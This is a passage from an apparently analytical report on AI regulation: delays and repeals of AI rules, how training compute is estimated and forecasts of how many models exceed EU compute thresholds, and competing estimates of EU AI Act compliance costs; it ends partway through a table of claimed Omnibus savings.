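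The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date. The state's attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, or for a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". A business lobby has reason to want a delay, but its request has some merit, because companies can't easily prepare for rules that are still in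 draft. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. If the law starts on time, enforcement may be light for a while, and first-year costs and benefits may be lower than in a forecast that assumes full compliance.

### A forecast that nobody could score

The repeal of Biden's order also seems to have voided a forecasting question. In February 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations. Thirty-two forecasters took part, and the community forecast was 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. The question page gives no reason, but Trump revoked the order that day, which ended the reporting duty most likely to have produced such a finding.

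Annulment removes a forecast from the record without counting it as right or wrong, so the forecasters received no score. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 (close to perfect) if the outcome had been yes and 0.81 (very poor) if it had been no.

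The annulment also makes the 90% hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gave the order a 50% chance of surviving long enough, and the government a 95% chance of making the finding if it did. If she expected Metaculus to annul the question after a repeal, she would lose nothing by ignoring the chance of repeal and should enter 95%. If she expected a repeal to count as a no, she should enter 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. The 90% could therefore reflect great confidence that the order would survive, or no opinion about its survival, so an official could not have used this question to learn whether the reporting system would still exist in 2026.

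### The tally

| Rule | Planned date | What happened | Applied as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | Applied on the date set in 2016 | Yes |
| US chip controls of 2022 | October 2022 | Took effect within two weeks; later revised repeatedly | Yes |
| AI Act, original bans | February 2025 | Applied on time, at first without fines | Yes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Applied on time, without harmonised standards | Yes |
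| AI Act, high-risk rules | August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, and amended | No |
| Biden's executive order, reporting duties | From October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | For less than 15 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 for most duties | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 | No |
| California SB 1047 | From 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No |
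| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Took effect on time | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced in May 2026 | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | January 2027 | Detailed rules in draft as of October 2026 | Not yet due |

Five of the ten rules whose dates have arrived took effect as written and on time, but that share depends heavily on what goes into the table. Treating the AI Act as a single rule that missed its schedule lowers it to three out of eight. Also leaving out SB 1047, which never became law, raises it to three out of seven. Adding every AI bill introduced in American state legislatures would bring it close to zero, because most bills fail. Forecasts for proposed rules therefore need a much lower starting probability than forecasts for rules that have passed.

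The choice of cases also biases the count in both directions. The table includes the GDPR and the 2022 chip controls because they have been in force long enough to evaluate, which selects for rules that took effect. Controversial rules are also more likely to be included because they attract more forecasts and attention, but their opponents work harder to delay or repeal them. The table omits minor AI rules that took effect without dispute and all rules from outside Europe and the United States. The ten outcomes are not independent, since Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule were both dropped after the same change of president. Those two cases are therefore weaker evidence than two separate failures would be.

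Long notice periods may make rules more likely to be delayed or changed, because they leave time for elections, lobbying and missed deadlines. The chip controls took effect within two weeks of publication, before anyone could organise a repeal. The parts of the AI Act due after six and 12 months took effect on time, while the high-risk rules, due after two and three years, did not. But most of the Act's other rules took effect on time after two years, as the GDPR had, and the high-risk rules relied most on unfinished standards. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a long notice period from the effect of how much work officials still had to do after the law passed.

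## How many models compute thresholds cover

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply above a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and the largest training runs grow every year. About four models exceeded the threshold in December 2023, when legislators agreed on it. By mid-2025 more than 30 probably did, and forecasters expected more than 100 by the end of 2028. Legislators who choose a compute threshold also assume that training compute will keep tracking what models can do. That link has weakened since 2024, because developers have found other ways to improve their models.

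### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust them takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

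Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters and was trained on slightly more text, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation for processing long passages. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7% higher.

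Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed achieved, usually 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, such a cluster passes 10^25 operations after about 18 days and reaches Llama's total after about 67. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers guess some of the inputs.

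Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's published figures say that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, whereas a calculation using all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25.

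The law also doesn't make clear what counts toward the "cumulative" compute used for training. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments. They would also exclude the compute that other models use to generate training text, because developers can reuse that text and outsiders can rarely tell where it came from. But they acknowledge that the Act's introductory recitals list generating such text among the activities that count. Whether a model near the threshold exceeds it could therefore depend on how the law is read.

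### Models with undisclosed compute

Most leading developers publish neither parameter counts nor token counts. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many of their models from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to another model's score on each curve and takes the median.

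To check the method, Epoch AI withheld the known figure for one model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Errors of this size could place a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic. If that estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10^24 or as high as 3.5 × 10^25.

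Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and eight of the speculative entries have no figure. It also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot confidently rule out. The count would rise to 55 if all of those were above the threshold, and it would fall if any of the 33 were actually below it.

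These errors don't all cancel out in the total. As developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute behind newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI chose not to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, and listed the model based on its performance and Google's resources.

### The forecasts

Epoch AI wrote in April 2024 that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. It believes the first model to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is close for a trend extrapolation, but forecasting how many models will follow requires more assumptions.

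In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower. They allotted 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the largest model's share.

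The distribution of model sizes explains most of the result. Models in one size band have together used about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size. Since each larger model uses ten times as much compute, the two bands contain roughly equal numbers of models, about 15 a year in the median forecast. As the largest training run grows, more of these bands lie above a fixed threshold. The median forecasts imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

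Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. Epoch AI assumed that spending on hardware for that run would roughly triple each year, reaching $200 billion in 2030. With better chips and longer runs, the compute used in the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then extended the trends in how many notable models appear each year and how many of them come within a factor of ten of the largest, and drew the models' sizes from the historical spread. An earlier version assumed $300 billion, but Epoch AI lowered the figure after calculating how much electricity all the training runs would need.

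The table gives median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning. Epoch AI dates its figures to the start of the following year.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
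| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | over 200 |

The forecasts for the next year or two are close, but they are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database omits many smaller models, so both counts are more likely to be too low than too high as the threshold falls further behind the largest training runs. The uncertainty also grows quickly. In its other scenarios, Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, and 528 if AI development proves very profitable and many companies join in.

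Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. They had used data from the same years to build the method, which makes the result weaker evidence of its accuracy. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's list had 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

Erben and colleagues made a forecast with far wider margins, too wide to be of much use to a regulator deciding how many people to hire. Across their intervals for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the lowest bound was 25 and the highest was 2,007.

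### What the counts show so far

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list by mid-2025 already exceeded the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Reaching the year-end forecasts of seven or ten would have required several more such models in the second half of the year.

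It is hard to tell whether that happened. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list still ended with models released by mid-2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months. That is consistent with rapid growth, but it is too imprecise to show whether the total was 51 or 119.

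Even a current list would need adjusting before anyone could use it to score the forecasts. Epoch AI's forecast counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, as one model. But Epoch AI's list has separate entries for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on existing frontier models.

The European Commission is better placed to count models above the threshold, because providers must notify it of them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the Commission's AI Office has received information from providers since 2025, but does not give the number of models notified. Some of that information may have been slow to arrive. Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official in March as saying that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including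 the training data summaries that the law requires.

The number of notified models will probably differ from the number above the compute threshold. The Act covers only models on the EU market, which may exclude some of the Chinese models on Epoch AI's list, and Meta was still training one of the 33, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI listed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which include nearly all those on the list. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora could add to the number. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the Act's chapter on general-purpose models would cover them, but the Commission's guidelines generally treat large text-to-video models as general-purpose.

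### What officials expected

When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under Biden's since-revoked order in September 2024, it estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the order's thresholds for models and computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that reporting would take these companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

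The department was estimating how many companies the thresholds covered at the time, and its range was very wide even though it had surveyed developers in January 2024. The low end, zero, was probably already too low. By July 2024 xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, with a theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second at eight-bit precision, twice the order's threshold for clusters. The upper end looks more reasonable. The department expected the number of companies to grow, but noted that it would also update the thresholds, which might limit the growth. It never finalized the rule, so nobody can check how many companies would have reported.

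The number of companies is much steadier than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company can do some compliance work, such as writing a safety framework, once for several models, so costs and enforcement work should grow, but more slowly than the model count. The unit responsible for the Commission's new powers over these models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all the models in Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026 were covered, the unit would have between a third and three-quarters of a person per model.

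### Does compute still track capability?

For several years, the case for using compute as a proxy for capability was strong. Most improvement came from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and models with more pre-training compute predicted text better. Compute was always less closely tied to practical skills. According to Erben and colleagues, it helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. This is a problem for safety rules because a regulator may be worried about one particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

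Reasoning at run time has further weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they can often give better answers if they compute for longer. None of this computation counts as training. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them.

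Post-training, in which developers refine a model after pre-training, counts toward compute thresholds, but it can improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training, mostly to improve reasoning. Erben and colleagues also describe Tülu 405B, a refined version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One step, which trained the model to prefer better answers, raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. They call this gain marginal, but warn that similar techniques can greatly improve particular capabilities.

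The Commission's guidelines set a separate compute threshold for companies that post-train another company's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts thousands of businesses that make small changes, but it would also exempt a company that used as large a share of compute for post-training as DeepSeek did.

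In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). A student with 10 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the European threshold of 10^25, however large its teacher was. If regulators also counted the compute the teacher used to generate the training text, the total would rise but would still exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Small models can be highly capable. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold, although o4-mini is much better at mathematics than GPT-4, which is above it.

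The compute needed for a given level of performance also falls every year, by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. A capability that required 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would require 1.7 × 10^24 three years later on the slow estimate, and 7 × 10^22 on the fast one. No fixed threshold can correspond to the same capability for long when the plausible range is this wide.

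But developers have mostly used these savings to train better models, not to spend less on training. Erben and colleagues found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, still faster than efficiency, though they stress that efficiency is hard to measure. The developers with the most compute therefore still tend to have the most capable models. Training compute remains a fairly good guide to which models are at the frontier, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

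A fixed threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a statement that many models were probably above the European threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" in a law that began with definitions based on how people use AI.

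### A first filter

Supporters of thresholds reply that compute only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, so some mistakes are acceptable if officials correct them later. Heim and Koessler made this defence in 2024, and Kumar and Manning cite it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model. Outsiders can check the estimate against the hardware, and training at this scale costs so much that small companies rarely come near the threshold.

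Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

In practice, the compute threshold does more than select models for closer review. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments for exempting a model, the full duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a cautious provider will comply from the start. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold only if officials or their scientific advisers notice it, since nobody had to report it. The case for using the threshold as a first filter is strongest where regulators have enough staff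 to examine doubtful cases both above and below it, which becomes harder as the number of models grows.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year so that it would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under the forecasts above, the higher threshold would soon cover too many models as well. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's is about 30.

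Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates on Epoch AI's list exceed that, though some of the eight without estimates may too.

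A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but one company's training run would change the duties of all the others. When planning a model, developers could not be sure where the threshold would be, and the leading developer could influence it by choosing what to disclose. A relative threshold would also exempt models just as capable as those that worried regulators a few years earlier. That exemption is reasonable if society has learned to cope with those capabilities, but not if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank. Regular reviews would give developers more warning, but the threshold would be out of date some of the time.

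It is unclear when the European Commission will act on its duty to update the threshold. In 2025 MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update it. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 therefore applies to the law only if the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would cut the median forecast from 165 models to 81, a larger change than most errors in estimating compute are likely to cause.

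## What compliance with the EU AI Act was expected to cost

In April 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules would cost companies €100 million to €500 million a year by 2025. Three months later an American think tank, using prices from the same table as the Commission, put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Neither estimate can yet be checked against actual costs, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which will first apply in December 2027. So far there are only revised estimates and some spending on preparation. But both totals come from multiplying a handful of inputs, and later evidence bears on most of those inputs.

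### The Commission's calculation

The cost estimates come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study uses the Standard Cost Model, which calculates the cost of each task a rule requires by multiplying hours by wages. It bases the hours on standard German government tables and sets the wage at €32 an hour. Work on training data, for example, takes about 86 hours per system and costs €2,763. For some requirements, the study adds the cost of software, security testing or part of a data scientist's salary.

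| Requirement | Hours | Other spending | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | – | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | 37 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113 | – | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| All five | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) counted only training data, documentation and information as costs to a normal supplier. These come to €10,780, rounded to €10,000. It left out robustness and accuracy because a company that follows standard procedures has to make sure its product works anyway. It left out human oversight because that cost falls mainly on the company that uses the system.

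Officials then applied a *business-as-usual factor*, the share of a compliance cost that firms would have borne without the rule. They expected companies to fold much of the new work into their ordinary testing, and put the extra cost at about two-thirds of the maximum, or €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. The rest is multiplication:

total cost = AI investment × high-risk share × (cost per system ÷ value of a system)

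The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that compliance would add "roughly 4-5%" to that cost (the exact figures are 3.5% to 4.1%). It applied that percentage to €65 billion, the higher of two forecasts of AI investment in the EU in 2025, and got about €3 billion. It then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which gives €150 million to €450 million. The Commission published this range as €100 million to €500 million.

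Officials estimated that having an outside body review the paperwork to prove compliance would cost an extra €3,000 to €7,500 per system. They expected only about 5% of all AI systems to need this review, at a total cost of around €100 million.

The Commission called its total a maximum, but the total left out the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that users would spend overseeing each system that needed oversight. It was a maximum in some other respects. The Commission used the higher investment forecast, and it noted that companies in sensitive fields would take more than average care even without a law.

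The estimate of €170,000 for an average AI system is weakly supported. Renda and colleagues found prices of $100,000 to $300,000 for a custom system on the websites of software and marketing companies, and settled on $200,000, or about €170,000. They say the exact value is secondary because they asked experts to judge compliance costs as a percentage of it. But they calculated those costs from hours of work. If the average system cost €85,000, the same €65 billion would buy twice as many systems, and the total compliance cost would double unless each system also took half as long to bring into compliance.

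### How the same table gave €31 billion

The higher estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which the news site Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

CEPS, which had led the original study, worked out where the €31 billion probably came from. The full €29,277 is 17.2% of the cost of a €170,000 system. In the higher forecast, AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 totals about €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

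CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had applied the cost of the high-risk rules to every AI system in Europe, although the study had assumed that only 10% would be high-risk. It added that Mueller had made no allowance for business as usual. Correcting the coverage alone reduces the total from €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion. Applying the study's own business-as-usual factor as well reduces it to €2.4 billion over the five years.

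Mueller defended the coverage by pointing out that sectors containing high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the Act regulates only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, not timetabling programs. Even if 35% were the right share, the total cost would be about €11 billion.

Whether to deduct business as usual from the costs is harder to settle. When a Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies already have to make their systems accurate and robust in order to sell them, Mueller replied that this undermined the case for a law. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. A rule can still be worth having for the companies that cut corners. But it brings the others little cost and little benefit, so anyone who deducts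 business as usual from the costs should also deduct it from the benefits. The Commission did not quantify the benefits, so nobody can check whether it did this.

A critic could have found a stronger argument in the same study. With 10% coverage and an allowance for business as usual, Renda and colleagues estimated compliance costs of €347 million to €726 million in 2025. With the same coverage and the same high investment forecast, the Commission's method gives about €290 million. The difference is mostly because Renda and colleagues included robustness and human oversight, discounted by about 36%, whereas the Commission left them out. They also gave an upper figure of €1.45 billion that included certification, but they assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, while the Commission's proposal let most providers check their own.

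Some critics of the €31 billion estimate were also dissatisfied with the official figures. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson examined both and listed topics on which they thought the Commission should say more.

The €31 billion estimate remained in use after the rebuttal. The Parliament Magazine put it in the headline of an advocacy article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites research from 2025. By 2025, most of the five years in the forecast had passed, and the high-risk rules had not applied in any of them.

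### The missing quality management systems

The Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to build one, have it audited and take one AI product through assessment. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year. The company could therefore spend more on quality management than on developing the AI system.

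The Commission's total excludes the cost of quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already have quality management and that including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for makers of lifts or medical devices, who need such a system to get their products certified anyway. The Commission presumed that sellers of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, also have one, reasoning that no customer would risk their reputation on a product without proper quality control. It offered no comparable argument for a start-up that sells recruitment software.

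Companies that already had a system would still have to pay to comply. Renda and colleagues estimated that upgrading the system and assessing one product would cost €117,750 to €174,800. That includes €62,550 for a separate information-security system and its audit, which they only expected to become best practice.

Mueller's claim that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 also comes from these figures. CEPS complained that he had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400, but Renda and colleagues add the same numbers themselves and give a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year. The Commission official made the better objection that the figures describe a company with 100 employees, while Mueller applied them to companies with up to 50. For a company with 50 employees, the study gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000.

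The evidence for these amounts is thin. The numbers come mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, who described a typical case from the medical-device industry. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic. The estimates for very small companies also include a full-time employee to look after the system, at €62,400 a year, but a company of ten people would be unlikely to hire one.

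### How many systems are high-risk

Mueller and the Commission agreed that the total cost depends heavily on the share of AI systems classed as high-risk. The Commission based its estimate of 5% to 15% on the reasoning that high-risk uses are exceptional, not on a survey. It acknowledged that it could not estimate the cost precisely until legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses.

appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, later tried to classify real systems. For appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it went through more than 100 systems that companies use in functions such as personnel and marketing, applying the draft law as it then stood. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% low-risk. Most of the remaining 40% had no clear classification, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18% to nearly 58%.

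These systems were not a random sample. *Risk Classification Database* (2024), from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, traces them to a library of use cases from a project with the German economics ministry, which may have favoured ambitious or unusual applications. Legislators also later exempted systems that fall within a listed field but pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that the 2023 classification does not account for this exemption. The Commission assumed that at most 20% of systems would benefit from it. Reducing appliedAI's 18% by a fifth gives about 14%, just inside the Commission's original range.

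A larger study found a higher share, but it classified start-ups by their riskiest use case. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language model to classify 628 German AI start-ups, and researchers checked the results by hand. They reached a conclusion for 559, of which 142, or 25.4%, were high-risk. The institute concluded that there are more high-risk start-ups than people commonly assume. But this method counts a start-up as high-risk even if only one of its products is. If every start-up had two products with independent risks, 25.4% of start-ups would be high-risk if only about 14% of products were.

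Neither study measures the high-risk share of *spending*, which the Commission's formula requires. A hospital's diagnostic system may cost far more than a marketing tool, so a count of systems may understate that share. Companies may also redesign or drop products to avoid the high-risk category. The boundary of the category was still unsettled in mid-2026, when the Commission was consulting on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The evidence does not support the bottom of the Commission's range, and it makes a share between 14% and 18% a reasonable assumption for now.

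### How much Europe invests in AI

The investment figure is even less certain. Renda and colleagues took two forecasts of the world market from commercial research firms and assigned 22% of each to the EU, its share of AI software revenue in 2019. This gave estimates of €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion for EU investment in 2025. The two forecasts already differed by a factor of three for 2020.

Using official statistics, Commission researchers Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated in *AI Watch* that EU investment in AI was €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020, above both of the commercial figures for that year. They expected it to pass €30 billion by 2025 if growth continued. The market research firm IDC forecast more than $50 billion in AI spending in 2025, but for Europe rather than the EU, as reported in Digitalisation World's *European spending on Artificial Intelligence to reach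 $22 billion*.

The only recent estimate of actual investment is far larger, at €257 billion for the EU in 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Commission used patents and university courses to decide how much of Europe's spending on staff, equipment and research to attribute to AI. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* gives a range of €220 billion to €294 billion, with 41% going to skills and 37% to data and equipment.

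It would be a mistake to put the OECD's €257 billion into the 2021 formula, which would give an annual cost of nearly €1.2 billion with 10% of systems high-risk. The formula treats each €170,000 of investment as another system to document, and much of the OECD's total consists of salaries, training and computers. Evas and colleagues also counted skills and equipment, however, and growth can't explain the difference either, because investment would have had to multiply by two and a half every year to go from €16 billion in 2020 to €257 billion in 2023. Most of the increase must come from the change of method. Nobody seems to have measured actual investment using the Commission's 2021 definition, so €30 billion to €65 billion is still the best range available.

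The number of affected companies provides a check on the 2021 formula for estimating high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, estimated that 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees use AI. It assumed that a third of these also develop AI and that the rules affect a tenth of the developers, or 7,425 companies. At the same 10% share, the 2021 formula implies about 38,000 new high-risk systems in 2025, or about five per affected company that year. Yet in 2021 the Commission had assumed that most small and medium-sized companies produce only one or two AI applications a year, including those that are not high-risk.

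Including foreign suppliers and companies with fewer than ten employees would close part of this gap. The formula also counts one expensive system as several cheap ones, assuming that an expensive system needs more compliance work. Still, if each of the 7,425 companies brought out two high-risk systems a year and spent €7,000 on compliance for each, the total would be only €104 million, at the bottom of the published range.

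### What the Commission revised in 2025

In the 2025 document, the Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, since most of it did not yet apply. It repeated the earlier figures of up to €10,000 per system and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and gave no new total per system. But it expected higher costs because the standards were late, legislators had added duties, and companies might have to look abroad for certification bodies.

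The Commission estimated that the lack of standards would raise compliance costs by an average of 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year on top of the 2021 estimate. It based this on a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, which received 44 responses. When asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% of respondents said over 80% more, 13% said 50% to 80% more, and 27% said 20% to 50% more. The others gave no figure.

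The 34% seems to be an error. It is exactly the average one gets by using 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups and counting the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as zero. Among those who did answer, the average increase is about 57%, which would make the extra cost €113 million to €340 million. The survey is also weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 or 30 respondents, and companies that want a postponement have a reason to give high figures.

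The Commission also changed the hourly labour cost it assumed, without drawing attention to the change. To estimate the cost of registering a system, officials used €40 an hour, because labour in information services had cost an average of €37.19 in 2020. The 2021 calculation had used €32 for the same sector, which most experts at a workshop held by Renda and colleagues had already called too low for AI specialists. Nearly all of the Commission's €10,780 estimate is labour, so it would rise to about €13,500 at €40 an hour.

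The formula also counts each system only once, in the year someone pays for it. But the documentation cost includes €3,200 for 5% of a data scientist's working year, which will presumably recur for as long as the system is in use. A 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, put the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine. That is closer to the earlier estimates for quality management than to any figure in the Commission's table.

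### What the Omnibus was supposed to save

The Commission claimed that its Omnibus amendments would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Hardly any of that saving comes from costs included in its 2021 estimate for complying with the high-risk rules. The saving therefore does not show that the Omnibus removed most of that burden, even though it is close to the top of the range the Commission gave in 2021 for the whole cost.

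| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | In the 2021 estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | No, legislators added the duty later |
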